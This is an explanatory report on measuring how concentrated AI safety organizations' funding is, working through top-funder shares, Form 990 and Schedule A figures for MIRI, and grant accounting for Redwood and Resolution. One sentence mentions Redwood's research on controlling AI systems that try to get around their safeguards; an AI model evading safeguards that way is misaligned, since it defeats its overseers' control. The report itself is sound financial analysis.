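# Where AI safety organizations get their money: measuring funding concentration from grantees' accounts

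## How is funding concentration measured from the grantee's side?

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and training that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. AI companies fund and staff part of this work themselves. Nonprofits, think tanks and university groups do much of the rest. They depend on grants and donations, and a handful of very rich people supply a large part of that money. Funding concentration is the degree to which a field, or a single organization in it, gets its money from few sources.

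Most estimates of funding concentration in AI safety start with the donors. An analyst adds up what each funder gave in a year and divides the largest figure by the total to get that funder's donor-side share. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for grant seekers and donors from the funding platform Manifund, contains enough figures for such an estimate. Manifund puts the 2025 giving of Coefficient Giving, the field's largest grantmaker, at $409 million. The eight funders with a positive figure for that year total about $566 million, so Coefficient's donor-side share is 72%. On Manifund's forecasts for 2026, the share falls to 54% even though Coefficient's own giving more than doubles, because several other funders plan to give far more. These shares are rough. Manifund describes many of its figures as best guesses and warns that some money may be counted twice, and $85 million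 of the $409 million comes from a fund for global catastrophic risks, a wider category than AI.

Even if that 72% were exact, it would not show how the money is divided among organizations. Coefficient could supply 72% of the pool by paying 72% of every organization's costs, or by paying all the costs of some large organizations and none of the others'. The director of a small policy group who wants to know whether it would survive losing its biggest donor has to look at the group's own accounts.

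A recipient-side measure starts from grantees' accounts. The analyst uses each organization's tax returns, annual reports and survey answers to work out what fraction of its income came from one funder, then combines the results into a figure for the field.

### Recipients, funders and go-betweens

The recipients fall into four main kinds, and Coefficient's account of its grantmaking, *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), has examples of each. Research nonprofits do technical or empirical work. Redwood Research develops ways to keep AI systems under control even if those systems try to get around their safeguards, and Epoch AI publishes data on the progress of AI. Policy groups study or argue for rules. They include think tanks that also cover many other subjects, such as RAND and the Center for a New American Security. Training programs bring people into the field. MATS pairs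 early-career researchers with mentors, and BlueDot Impact had put more than 4,500 people through its online courses by October 2025. University groups form around a professor or a center. Percy Liang's group at Stanford, for example, built a test of AI models' hacking skills with Coefficient's support.

Funding concentration is harder to measure for a university research group than for an organization with its own accounts. Redwood has its own accounts, but a Stanford research group is only a tiny part of Stanford's. Expressing a grant to that group as a percentage of Stanford's income would be meaningless. The analyst needs the group's own budget, which universities seldom publish.

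Funders vary more in kind. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, directs money that comes mainly from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors, designing giving plans and recommending grants. Pooled funds collect money from several donors and decide centrally how to grant it. One of them, the Astralis Foundation, has more than a dozen donors in several countries. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs rounds in which part-time evaluators recommend grants, funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype. Money from the AI industry is newer. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, made no AI safety grants in 2025, and Manifund expects $250 million from it in 2026. Governments also fund some research. Two US agencies, DARPA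 and the National Science Foundation, do so through a joint program for universities.

Some organizations both receive and make grants. BlueDot received a three-year grant of $25.6 million from Coefficient in 2025 and has made 1,276 small grants worth $9.15 million, almost all of them in 2026. Someone who adds up every funder's giving may therefore count the same dollar twice, once when Coefficient pays it to BlueDot and again when BlueDot grants it to someone else.

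Three arrangements put an intermediary between the donor and the work. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. According to the IRS, the US tax authority, the charity takes legal control of the money once the donor has paid it in, but the donor can still advise on where it goes. A regrantor is a person who uses their own judgment to give away a budget that someone else has provided. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* reports that 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million. A fiscal sponsor, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025), is a tax-exempt charity that receives and manages money for a project without that status, but Nonprofit Law Blog's *Do you really know what 'fiscal sponsorship' is?* adds that the law doesn't define the term and that people use it for several different relationships. In all three arrangements, the name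 on the payment may not be that of the person whose money it was, so the analyst has to decide which name to count.

### The top-funder share

Once that decision is made, the basic quantity is a simple fraction. For organization j, the top-funder share is

s_j = (money from the largest funder of j) / (income of j)

A group that received $4 million over the period, $3 million of it from one foundation, has a top-funder share of 0.75, or 75%. The top funder is whichever one gave that particular group the most, so two groups can have the same 75% share even if one gets that money from Good Ventures and the other from a donor unknown to the rest of the field.

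People who study nonprofits in general tend to measure concentration across types of revenue rather than individual funders. Their standard tool is the Hirschman–Herfindahl index, which economists first used for trade and industry. It is the sum of the squares of each source's share of revenue, and it reaches 1 when everything comes from one source. *The Adoption and Use of the Hirschman–Herfindahl Index in Nonprofit Research* (Chikoto, Ling and Neely, 2016) reviews how researchers apply the index and finds that they treat types of revenue, such as contributions, earned income and investment income, as the sources. The number of types has ranged from three to nineteen, depending mostly on what data the researchers had. The paper includes an example of how much the grouping matters. One organization has three streams of $1, $49 and $50, and another has $25, $25 and $50. If a researcher merges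 the first two streams, both organizations score 0.50. With the streams kept separate, they score 0.490 and 0.375.

Measuring concentration by revenue category doesn't work for a field that depends on philanthropy, because the most common US data set puts gifts from individuals, grants from foundations and grants from governments into one category, contributions. A research group that gets every dollar from one foundation therefore scores 1, and so does a group with a thousand small donors and no other income. Bridgespan (2025), a report from a nonprofit consultancy, also explicitly defines concentration by revenue category. It found that most US nonprofits, whatever their size, rely on one main category of revenue. This isn't evidence that most rely on one funder, so the finding is not aMeaningful baseline for AI safety.

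Computing the index exactly over individual funders instead would require a full list of donors and amounts, which hardly any organization publishes. The top-funder share requires only two numbers, and outsiders can sometimes find both. If that share is s, the index must lie between s² (when all the other funders are tiny) and s, so for an organization that gets half its money from one funder, the index is between 0.25 and 0.5.

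Those two numbers still leave some choices open, starting with the denominator. Income is the natural one because accounts record it, but funders often think in terms of budgets. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017), for example, describes a grant intended to support about half of the annual budget of that institute, one of the oldest AI safety nonprofits. A third option is the organization's actual spending.

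Suppose a group budgets $10 million, raises $8 million, including $6 million from its largest funder, and spends $5 million. The funder's share is 60% of the budget, 75% of income and 120% of spending. All three figures are correct. The budget figure reflects what the funder intended when it made the grant, and becomes outdated if the plan changes. The spending figure shows how much of the year's work the grant could have paid for, and can exceed 100% when a group saves money. The income figure shows where the period's money came from, but income may include course fees or interest on savings. If $1 million of the $8 million came from such sources, the largest funder's share of donations alone would be 86%. An analyst who compares organizations has to treat these items the same way for each one, or a training program that charges fees will look more independent of its donors than a research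 group with equally few donors.

The next choice is the period, which can change the result more than the denominator does. Large grants in this field now often run for several years. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) lists examples including a renewal of $68 million over three years for Epoch AI and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood. If an organization receives a three-year grant of $68 million, raises another $10 million a year from other donors, and records the whole grant in the year it is signed, the funder's share is 87% in the first year and zero in the second and third. Over the three years together, the share is $68 million out of $98 million, or 69%, which fairly reflects how much the organization relied on that funder. The average of the three annual percentages is 29%, which is not a meaningful measure of that reliance.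 The analyst should therefore add up the money over the whole period before calculating the share.

Longer periods can also hide important changes. The research group Timaeus started in August 2023 with $143,000 from four people, which Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) presents as a success of regranting. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, a new organization to which Coefficient has granted $160 million. A single percentage for 2023 to 2026 would hide the early backers' role. The same problem affects figures for the whole field. Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and in September 2026 it expected to pass $1 billion for the year. If it does, about two thirds of the three-year total will fall in 2026, so a three-year average would mostly describe that year.

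This report calls a grantee dependent when its largest funder provides more than half of its income, unless the text gives another threshold. Above half, that funder gives more than all other sources combined. The threshold also matches what grantees appear to want. Coefficient Giving wrote in 2025 that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from a single source like Good Ventures. As a result, it noted, a dollar from another donor can "unlock" about one more dollar from Good Ventures. In general, an organization that accepts at most a fraction c of its income from one funder can take c/(1 − c) dollars from that funder for every dollar it raises elsewhere. That is one dollar if the limit is half and 33 cents if it is a quarter.

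Stricter rules exist. An accounting firm's advice page, *Build a More Resilient Nonprofit with Revenue Diversification*, recommends that no stream of revenue exceed 25% to 30% of the total, though a stream may contain many donors, and advice of this kind is a rule of thumb. The trouble with any threshold is that it turns a smooth quantity into a yes or a no. Groups at 49% and 51% are in practically the same position and land on opposite sides. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with a funder that aimed at "about half" of its budget, could have fallen on either side depending on how well its other fundraising went that year. (Whether a share of 51%, or of 90%, makes an organization less independent in what it does is a separate matter, and no choice of threshold settles it.)

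### From single organizations to the whole field

Suppose now that an analyst has a top-funder share for each of n organizations. There are three common ways to boil the list down to one number. One can count the organizations above the threshold:

P = (number of organizations with s_j above one half) / n

One can take the ordinary average of the shares, in which a group of three people weighs as much as an institute of a hundred:

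M = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n) / n

Or one can weight each organization by its size:

W = Σ w_j s_j

where w_j is the income of organization j divided by the income of all n organizations together, so that the weights add up to 1.

These three measures are easy to confuse because all are percentages and all seem to describe how concentrated the field is. In nonprofit journalism, for example, the Institute for Nonprofit News reports that 49% of its member newsrooms drew on four or more streams of revenue in 2025, and that foundation grants make up 48% of the members' total revenue. The first figure is a share of newsrooms, while the second is a share of dollars, so a few large newsrooms could account for much of it.

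The weighted mean has a property that the other two lack: it connects the grantees' side to the donors' side. To see this, pick one funder, call it A, and let s_j now stand for A's share of organization j, whether or not A happens to be the largest funder there. Write a_j for the money that A gave to j, R_j for the income of j, and R for the income of all organizations together. Then s_j = a_j / R_j and w_j = R_j / R. Multiply the two and R_j cancels:

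w_j s_j = a_j / R

Add this up over all organizations and the right-hand side becomes everything A gave, divided by everything the field received. That is A's donor-side share, D. So

D = Σ w_j s_j

The identity holds however A distributes its money, but it requires both sides to cover the same organizations, money and period, which they rarely do in practice. The donor-side total of $566 million above contains only gifts from the funders on Manifund's list, while the grantees' income also includes fees, interest, government contracts and gifts from unlisted donors. If the two sides did match, correct calculations from either would give the same D, so a disagreement would mean there was an error or a difference in coverage.

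Averaging top-funder shares, instead of the shares that come from the single funder A, can overstate how much of the field's money comes from one donor. An organization's largest funder gives it at least as much as any other funder does, so the income-weighted mean of top-funder shares is at least as high as any one funder's share of the field's money, and it may be much higher. Suppose ten institutes have equal incomes, and a different founder funds each one entirely. The weighted mean of top-funder shares is then 100%, although each founder supplies only 10% of the field's money and none dominates it.

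### An example with ten organizations

The identity fixes only the weighted mean, and the other two summaries can differ from it. In a hypothetical field of ten organizations, two are large, with incomes of $20 million each, and eight are small, with incomes of $2 million each, for a total of $56 million. Funder A provides 25% of each large organization's income and 75% of each small one's.

According to the organizations' accounts, A gives $5 million to each of the two large organizations and $1.5 million to each of the eight small ones, for totals of $10 million and $12 million. A therefore supplies $22 million of the $56 million, a donor-side share of 39%. Eight of the ten organizations get most of their money from A, but an observer who knew only the donor-side share would probably describe A as important but far from dominant. The unweighted mean of A's share is 65%, which matches none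 of the ten organizations but is much closer than 39% to the share at those eight.

In the reverse case, A provides 90% of each large organization's income and 25% of each small one's. It gives $36 million to the large organizations and $4 million to the small ones, a total of $40 million, or 71% of the same $56 million. A now dominates the field by the donor-side measure, but only two of the ten organizations get more than half of their income from it.

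| | A pays 25% of the large, 75% of the small | A pays 90% of the large, 25% of the small |
|---|---|---|
| A's giving, out of $56 million | $22 million | $40 million |
| Donor-side share, equal to the income-weighted mean | 39% | 71% |
| Organizations with more than half from A | 80% | 20% |
| Unweighted mean of A's share | 65% | 38% |

Between the two cases, A's donor-side share almost doubles while the proportion of organizations that depend on A falls by three quarters. The two measures move in opposite directions because A's share of an organization's income is related to the organization's size. The unweighted mean share is higher than the weighted mean when A's share is larger in small organizations, and lower when it is larger in large ones. The weighted mean minus the unweighted mean equals the covariance of income and share (a measure of how far the two rise together) divided by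 the average income. Readers therefore can't infer one mean from the other without knowing whether A provides a larger share of income in larger organizations.

The second case also shows why it is a mistake to assume that A is every organization's top funder. The eight small organizations get 25% of their money from A, and the source of the other 75% is unspecified. If one other funder provides all of it, each of the ten organizations depends on a single funder, but only two depend on A. The weighted mean of the top-funder shares is then 86%, compared with 71% for A's shares. It would be right to say that 20% of organizations depend on A, but badly wrong to say that 20% depend on their main funder.

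The proportion above the threshold is the right measure for the typical organization, because it is the fraction of boards that would have to replace most of their income if A closed. The unweighted mean is also about organizations, and it has the advantage of barely changing when a group moves from 49% to 51%. Both depend heavily on which small groups the analyst has found. Adding ten groups to the first case, each with $200,000 entirely from A, raises the proportion of dependent organizations from 80% to 90% and the unweighted mean from 65% to 83%, while A's donor-side share rises only from 39% to 41%.

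The weighted mean is the probability that a dollar picked at random from the field's income came from A. Small groups barely affect this figure, but leaving out a large one can change it considerably. Omitting one of the two big organizations from the first case raises A's apparent share of the money from 39% to 47%. In AI safety, the sizes differ by far more than ten to one. Coefficient's single grant to Resolution is about 17 times as large as the 1,276 grants in Manifund's BlueDot entry combined. An average over dollars therefore mostly reflects Resolution and a few others of its size, while an average over recipients mostly reflects people and groups that most donors have never met.

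## What do US tax returns reveal about an organization's donors?

Most of the larger US nonprofits file an annual return, Form 990, with the IRS. This is the first place to look for an organization's income and the amount its largest funder gave, the two numbers needed to calculate a top-funder share. The form reports income to the dollar. The public copy rarely names the largest funder, but an analyst can often use Schedule A, an attachment to the form, to work out the most that certain kinds of donor could have given.

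The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a good test case for this method. It publishes its tax returns, audited accounts and a list of large donors, and its main institutional funder announced the size of its grants. An analyst can therefore compare the limits inferred from the tax returns with the amounts the funder announced.

### Who files, and when

Which return an organization files depends mainly on its size. According to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, an entry in ProPublica's database of nonprofit returns, a tax-exempt organization can file a shorter form, 990-EZ, if it has less than $200,000 in revenue and less than $500,000 in assets. One with less than $50,000 in revenue only has to send the IRS an electronic postcard. Private foundations, which typically get their money from one person, family or company, file Form 990-PF instead.

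Many AI safety groups don't file their own tax returns. A university lab's money appears somewhere in the university's return, and the money of a project with a fiscal sponsor appears in the sponsor's. A charity in London generally doesn't file with the IRS.

The returns also lag well behind the gifts they report. They are due four and a half months after the end of the tax year, and organizations can get six more months. MIRI signed its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 on November 7, 2025, so a gift from January 2024 took about 22 months to appear in a public filing. Funding can change considerably in that time. The field's largest grantmaker roughly doubled its commitments between 2024 and 2025.

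### The revenue lines

Part VIII of Form 990 divides revenue by type. Line 1 covers contributions, with separate boxes for government grants, "all other contributions", and sources such as membership dues and fundraising events. Another box records how much of the total was not cash. Line 2 covers program service revenue, or fees for the charitable work itself, such as tuition for a course. Investment income, gains on the sale of assets and miscellaneous revenue have their own lines.

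These lines let an analyst separate gifts from earned income, and government grants from private ones, but not one private donor from another.

In 2024 MIRI had revenue of $1,534,913. Contributions made up $595,907 of it, or 39%, and they were all private. Investment income was larger, at $619,340, and asset sales brought in $274,675. The remaining $44,991 came from sources such as book sales and office-sharing fees. MIRI spent $6.5 million that year, so it paid for most of its work with money it had received earlier.

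Even the income figure depends on which accounts the analyst uses. MIRI's *Financial Statements* (2025), the audited accounts for the same year, reports revenue of $2,065,433. This differs from the revenue on Form 990 because the audited accounts include $558,102 in unrealized investment gains, which Form 990 leaves out of revenue, and subtract $27,580 in investment fees, which Form 990 lists as an expense. A donor who gave $400,000 in 2024 would have supplied 19% of the audited revenue, 26% of the revenue on the tax return and 67% of the contributions. In 2023 the audited revenue also included $224,584 for the free use of office space, but Form 990 leaves such gifts out of revenue, so an office donor's share of income on the tax return doesn't reflect the gift.

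MIRI's audited accounts divide its 2024 contributions into $422,338 of grants and contracts and $173,568 of other gifts, but they don't name the grantmakers. Auditors sometimes add a note when an organization gets much of its money from a few donors, and MIRI's accounts have no such note.

### Schedule B and the donor's own records

Schedule B of the return lists large donors. A charity generally has to enter the name, address and amount given for everyone who gave at least $5,000 during the year. If it passes the one-third test of public support explained below, it can instead use 2% of its contributions for the year as the threshold, when that exceeds $5,000. For MIRI in 2024, the threshold would have been $11,918.

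The IRS receives the full donor list, but federal disclosure rules let a public charity remove donors' names and addresses from the public copy of its return. The amounts remain public unless they would identify the donor. Private foundations, however, must disclose their donors' names.

Even without names, a Schedule B would let an analyst estimate the top funder's share by dividing the largest amount listed by the year's income. The result would be too low if a funder had paid through two legal entities, but it would be a sound minimum. However, the schedule is often missing from the copies that circulate. The 2024 return on MIRI's website, for example, goes from Schedule A to Schedule C, so anyone who wanted the amounts would have to request them.

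A donor's own tax filings can identify it when the grantee's return does not. Private foundations report the grants they paid on IRS *Form 990-PF* and must list the recipients. Public charities list their larger grants to US organizations on Schedule I of Form 990. An analyst can build a partial list of a grantee's donors by searching other organizations' returns for the grantee's name.

Intellispect, a website that compiles nonprofit returns, has done this for MIRI, listing 11 grants worth $669,612 in total alongside MIRI's 2021 return. The largest is $221,000 from the charity Founders Pledge for AI Impacts, a research project whose money went through MIRI's accounts. Several others came from sponsors of donor-advised funds, such as Schwab Charitable, so the payer's name doesn't identify the person who recommended the gift. These grants account for less than 3% of the $25.8 million in contributions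 MIRI received in 2021. Individuals who give directly don't file public returns, so this kind of search won't find them.

Matching a grant in a donor's records to the grantee's accounts takes some care. MIRI's accounts follow the calendar year, while Good Ventures' *Return of Private Foundation* for 2022–23 runs from July to June. A grant can also be listed under the name of a project instead of the organization that received the money. Good Ventures' *AI Impacts*, an entry in the foundation's online list of grants, lists AI Impacts as the recipient of $50,000 in November 2020, although the money went "via the Machine Intelligence Research Institute".

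### How Schedule A treats large gifts

The IRS uses Schedule A to decide whether a charity gets enough of its money from the public to count as a public charity rather than a private foundation, which faces stricter rules. The calculation discounts large private gifts, so it is useful for studying funding concentration.

Most charities that live on donations use Part II of the schedule, which has five steps.

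1. Add up all gifts and grants over five years: the year of the return and the four before it. Leave out any "unusual grants".
2. Add investment income and certain other income. The sum is total support. It does not include fees for the charity's own programs or gains from selling assets.
3. Take 2% of total support. This is the limit for each private donor over the whole five years.
4. For every donor who gave more than the limit, find the amount above it, and add these amounts together. Skip governments and publicly supported charities, whose gifts count in full however large they are.
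5. Subtract the result of step 4 from the gifts in step 1. What remains is public support, and public support divided by total support is the public support percentage.

If a charity has total support of $10 million, the limit is $200,000. If a private foundation gave it $3 million, $200,000 would count as public support and the other $2.8 million would count as excess. If a community foundation with many donors gave the same amount, all of it would count as public support, because the community foundation had to raise that money from the public.

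In broad terms, the exception for unusual grants lets a charity leave out a large, unexpected gift from a donor without close ties to it if counting the gift would endanger its status as a public charity. For example, one surprising bequest shouldn't turn a charity with thousands of small donors into a private foundation.

A charity with a public support percentage of at least 33⅓% automatically qualifies as a public charity. Between 10% and 33⅓%, it can still qualify if it explains in writing how its circumstances show that it depends on the public. Below 10%, it becomes a private foundation unless it qualifies on other grounds.

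Organizations that earn much of their income from fees may use Part III of the schedule instead. Part III counts program fees toward support and excludes gifts from "disqualified persons", who include substantial contributors, rather than counting them up to 2%. Percentages from the two parts are therefore not comparable.

### MIRI's calculation for 2020 to 2024

MIRI used Part II in its 2024 return, with these figures:

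| Five-year total, 2020–2024 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Gifts and grants | $16,327,484 |
| Investment income | $1,741,506 |
| Total support | $18,068,990 |
| Limit for each private donor (2% of total support) | $361,380 |
| Excess over the limit, all such donors together | $4,378,600 |
| Public support | $11,948,884 |
| Public support percentage | 66.13% |

The percentage for the previous window, 2019 to 2023, was 74.27%. MIRI passed the one-third test comfortably in both years.

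The excess also sets a ceiling on any one private donor's gifts. Write g_i for what donor i gave over the five years, T for total support and E for the excess. Then

E = Σ max(0, g_i − 0.02T)

where the sum covers every donor subject to the limit. None of the terms is negative, so no single term can be larger than E. It follows that

g_i ≤ E + 0.02T

For MIRI, the ceiling is $4,378,600 + $361,380, or about $4.74 million, which is 26% of total support. A donor could have given that much only if no other donor exceeded the limit. If exactly two private donors had exceeded it and given equal amounts, each would have given $2.55 million, or 14% of total support.

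Donors whose gifts are exempt from the limit could account for a much larger share of support. At least one private donor exceeded the limit, so private donors gave at least $4.74 million in total. That leaves at most $11.6 million of the $16.3 million in gifts for everyone else. A single publicly supported charity could have given all of that, or 64% of total support, without changing Schedule A. In general, an exempt donor's largest possible share is the public support percentage minus two percentage points, provided the return shows some gifts above the limit.

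Both ceilings apply only to the gifts that MIRI included. An analyst can check whether it omitted any by comparing the yearly columns of Schedule A with the contributions on each year's return, which ProPublica lists.

| Year | Contributions on that year's return | Gifts on the 2024 Schedule A | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $7,629,217 | $7,629,217 | $0 |
| 2021 | $25,771,321 | $5,307,865 | $20,463,456 |
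| 2022 | $1,598,557 | $1,593,505 | $5,052 |
| 2023 | $1,200,992 | $1,200,992 | $0 |
| 2024 | $595,907 | $595,905 | $2 |

The two sets of figures agree or nearly agree in four of the five years, but in 2021 more than $20 million is missing from Schedule A.

### A grant that exceeds the ceiling

In April 2020 MIRI (2020) announced its largest grant to date, $7,703,750 over two years from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). With about $1.06 million still to come from a 2019 grant, MIRI expected $4.38 million a year from Open Philanthropy, roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. MIRI spent $14.5 million over those two years, close to its prediction, and the $8.76 million it expected from Open Philanthropy is 60% of that.

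(The excess on Schedule A also rounds to $4.38 million. This is probably a coincidence, since a correct calculation would start from a donor's five-year total and not from one year's payments.)

Open Philanthropy's main funders were to provide around $6.24 million of the new grant, and Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, was to provide $1.46 million. Open Philanthropy later decided against the partnership with Delo, and other funders covered his share. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the Good Ventures foundation's entry for the grant, lists $6,243,750, exactly the full grant minus Delo's original share.

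The $6.24 million is $1.5 million above the ceiling, the most that any one private donor can have given according to Schedule A. The 2% limit applies to Good Ventures' gifts because ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* classes it as a private foundation. If MIRI had counted the grant as a gift from Good Ventures, the excess over that limit would have been at least $5.88 million instead of $4.38 million.

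The timing of the grant can't explain the conflict. Organizations sometimes record a multi-year grant in a single year, but MIRI can't have recorded all of this one in 2020, because its contributions from all donors that year were $75,000 less than the grant. It presumably recorded the rest in 2021. Both years fall inside the five-year window, so the split doesn't affect the total.

All of the money seems to have arrived. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists $14,758,050 from Open Philanthropy. The funder's own pages show almost the same total, $14.6 million, in recommended grants of $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017, $2,652,500 in 2019 and $7,703,750 in 2020.

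MIRI could have left the grant out as an unusual grant, but the yearly figures make this unlikely. Nothing is missing from 2020, and the amount missing from 2021 closely matches that year's noncash gifts (see below). The funder had also supported MIRI since 2016, so a large grant from it was probably not unexpected.

The remaining explanation is that MIRI treated some or all of the money as coming from a payer exempt from the 2% limit. Donor-advised funds at publicly supported charities, for example, are generally exempt.

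The previous year's percentage, 74.27%, supports this. Together with the gifts and investment income for 2019 to 2023, it implies an excess of about $4.25 million for those years, assuming that MIRI left out nothing in 2019. That is slightly less than the $4.38 million for 2020 to 2024. If Open Philanthropy's money had been part of the excess, the excess should have fallen by around $1.5 million when 2019 dropped out of the window, because about $1.6 million of Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant was not among the payments still due in 2020 and so belongs to 2019. Instead, the excess rose by about $0.13 million. New gifts can't have filled the gap, because all donors together gave only $0.6 million in 2024. The 2% limit was also lower in the later window, which adds some $70,000 to the excess for each large donor, but it would take about 15 other donors above the limit to make up the rest. MIRI's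 public list names only nine others who have given that much in their lifetimes.

So the excess probably comes from other donors, and MIRI probably counted Open Philanthropy's money as exempt. Whether that was right depends on which legal entity sent the payments, which can't be determined from MIRI's filings. Open Philanthropy wrote that it "recommended" the grant, which doesn't identify the payer. Good Ventures' online grant list shows that the foundation regarded $6.24 million as its own grant, but not which entity transferred the money. The foundation's tax returns for the years from July 2019 to June 2022 would be better evidence, because they should list MIRI as a recipient if Good Ventures paid it directly.

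The payer's legal form strongly affects the public support percentage. If the 2% limit had applied to Good Ventures' $6.24 million, MIRI's percentage would have been between 34% and 58% instead of 66%, depending on how much of the existing excess came from others. MIRI's actual reliance on Open Philanthropy would have been the same.

### The missing gifts of 2021

MIRI's revenue rose from $7.8 million in 2020 to $25.6 million in 2021. The 2024 Schedule A shows only $5.3 million in gifts for 2021, which is $20,463,456 less than the contributions reported on the 2021 return. That difference is within 1% of the $20,584,938 in noncash contributions that MIRI received in 2021, according to Intellispect's extract of that year's return.

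These noncash gifts were very likely cryptocurrency. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists an anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who gave in 2018 and 2021, first among its largest contributors, ahead of Open Philanthropy. MIRI's accounting policy is to record donated cryptocurrency at its market value on the day of the gift, even if the price falls later.

MIRI very likely left out nearly all of the cryptocurrency as unusual grants, though this is an inference. Part VI of Schedule A is for explanations, but its list of items to explain does not include unusual grants, and MIRI left that part blank. A reader with only the 2024 return could not tell that the five-year total omits more money than it includes.

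Adding the missing $20.5 million raises MIRI's total support for 2020 to 2024 from $18.1 million to $38.5 million. The missing gifts make up 53% of the new total. If they all came from the anonymous investor, MIRI got more than half of its support over those five years from one person, who doesn't appear in the public support calculation.

But some of the money may have come from others. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, has given MIRI $5.4 million in total. If all of Buterin's gifts were among the missing ones, the anonymous investor's share was at most $15.1 million, or 39%. MIRI's public documents therefore don't show whether it is above or below the threshold for single-funder dependence. The 26% ceiling from Schedule A doesn't apply to this donor.

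The same gifts make Open Philanthropy look less important. Its $7.7 million grant was only 23% of MIRI's revenue for 2020 and 2021, although Open Philanthropy had planned payments worth 60% of what MIRI expected to spend. The two figures differ because a large gift in 2021 raised MIRI's revenue for those two years without raising its spending much, and MIRI has since paid some of its expenses from savings.

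### What the percentage can establish about dependence

Databases and summaries often include a charity's public support percentage without the lines behind it. The percentage alone still gives a rough ceiling. If P is the percentage, the excess can't be more than the rest of total support, 100% − P. A private donor subject to the limit therefore gave at most

102% − P

of total support. For MIRI this is 36%, compared with the 26% that follows from the full schedule.

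A percentage above 52% thus means that no single such donor supplied most of the support on the schedule. But a charity can pass the IRS's own test with 33⅓% and still get up to 69% of its support from one foundation, so public charity status is poor evidence that an organization has several major funders.

A low percentage is harder to interpret, because the schedule adds together the excess from all large donors and the total doesn't show how many there are. Suppose one charity gets 82% of its support from a single foundation and the rest from many small donors. The foundation counts for 2% and the small donors for 18%, so the percentage is 20%. Another charity gets exactly 10% from each of ten foundations. Each counts for 2%, so the percentage is also 20%. The first charity would be in serious trouble without its main funder, whereas the second would have to replace a tenth of its budget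 if it lost one of its funders.

A high public support percentage can also mislead, by hiding dependence on one funder. An organization whose only income is an annual grant from one publicly supported charity has a public support percentage of 100% and a top-funder share of 100%. This matters in AI safety because donor-advised funds and pooled funds pay many of the grants. Before using the percentage to rule out dependence, an analyst must identify which large gifts came from exempt payers and compare five years of contributions with the gifts on Schedule A, as the MIRI case shows. Organizations that charge fees need a further correction because Part II leaves program fees out of total support, so a donor's share of total support can be well above its share of income.

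Many of the field's newer organizations do not yet report a public support percentage. A charity in its first five tax years ticks a box on Schedule A instead of calculating the percentage. One that gained charitable status in 2022 will first have to report it for 2027, in a return that may not appear until November 2028.

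## Why can an organization's revenue collapse while its work continues?

Organizations often record a grant in one year and spend it over several. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, received $9.4 million in contributions in 2023 and $9,659 in 2024. It still spent $2.9 million in 2024 and ended the year with $6.1 million in cash. A top-funder share calculated from the 2024 return alone would be a share of that $9,659, and it would leave out the funder that had paid for most of Redwood's work.

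### When a gift becomes income

Under accrual accounting, an organization records income when it becomes entitled to the money, whether or not the money has arrived. The Financial Accounting Standards Board's ASC 958-605 sets the rules for gifts to US nonprofits. *The basic accounting*, from PwC's guide for nonprofits, quotes the standard and explains that a promise to give counts in the period when the donor makes it and the recipient accepts it. An unconditional promise of $9 million over three years therefore counts almost entirely as income in the first year.

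The first-year figure is a little below $9 million, because money due later is worth less today. The IRS tells charities that use accrual accounting to report such a grant at its present value on Schedule A, and PKF O'Connor Davies' *Conditional Versus Unconditional Multi Year Grants* (2026) describes the same discounting in the foundation's books. With three payments of $3 million, the first on signing, and a discount rate of 5%, the grantee would record $8.58 million at once. It would record the other $422,000 gradually as the later payments came closer.

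According to PwC, a donor's instructions about how or when to use a gift don't delay the recipient in recording it as revenue. A grantee can record money in 2026 that it isn't allowed to spend until 2028. Conditions do cause a delay. PwC's *Conditions on contributions* explains that a gift is conditional only if the agreement sets a barrier the recipient must overcome and, if the recipient fails, releases the donor from paying or entitles the donor to its money back. Otherwise, the recipient records the gift immediately.

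In PwC's simplest example, a foundation promises an opera company $100,000 if the company raises as much from others. The company records no revenue until it has raised that money. If the foundation sends $50,000 in advance, the company records it as a debt because it may have to give the money back. Revenue can therefore come later than cash as well as earlier.

### One grant, several possible shares

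Some gifts are partly conditional. In another of PwC's examples, a donor promises a hospital $10 million for a new wing, half on signing and half when the finished building gets its certificate of occupancy. The hospital records $5 million in the first year and $5 million in the year it gets the certificate.

Resolution, the research organization that Timaeus merged with, has a much larger grant of this type. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant has a $108 million base and another $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. Coefficient is the only funder at the start, so its share of Resolution's grants and donations in 2026 is 100% under any accounting method. Its share in later years depends on when Resolution records the $52 million.

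Suppose that Resolution records the base in 2026 and then raises $20 million from other donors in each of the next two years. (It does hope to raise money from several sources later, but the amounts are invented, and the calculation ignores discounting.) Coefficient's share would then be:

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Three years together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution meets the conditions in 2027 | 100% | 72% | 0% | 80% |
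| Resolution meets the conditions in 2028 | 100% | 0% | 72% | 80% |
| Resolution never meets them | 100% | 0% | 0% | 73% |
| The whole $160 million counts as unconditional | 100% | 0% | 0% | 80% |

In several of the years marked 0%, Resolution would probably still be paying most of its staff with Coefficient's money.

The last row is a real possibility. A numerical hiring target would clearly be a barrier, but "compute needs" might not be, and the announcement doesn't give the wording of the conditions or the length of the grant. Some of the base may also not pay for Resolution's own work, since it includes a small budget for grants to other researchers.

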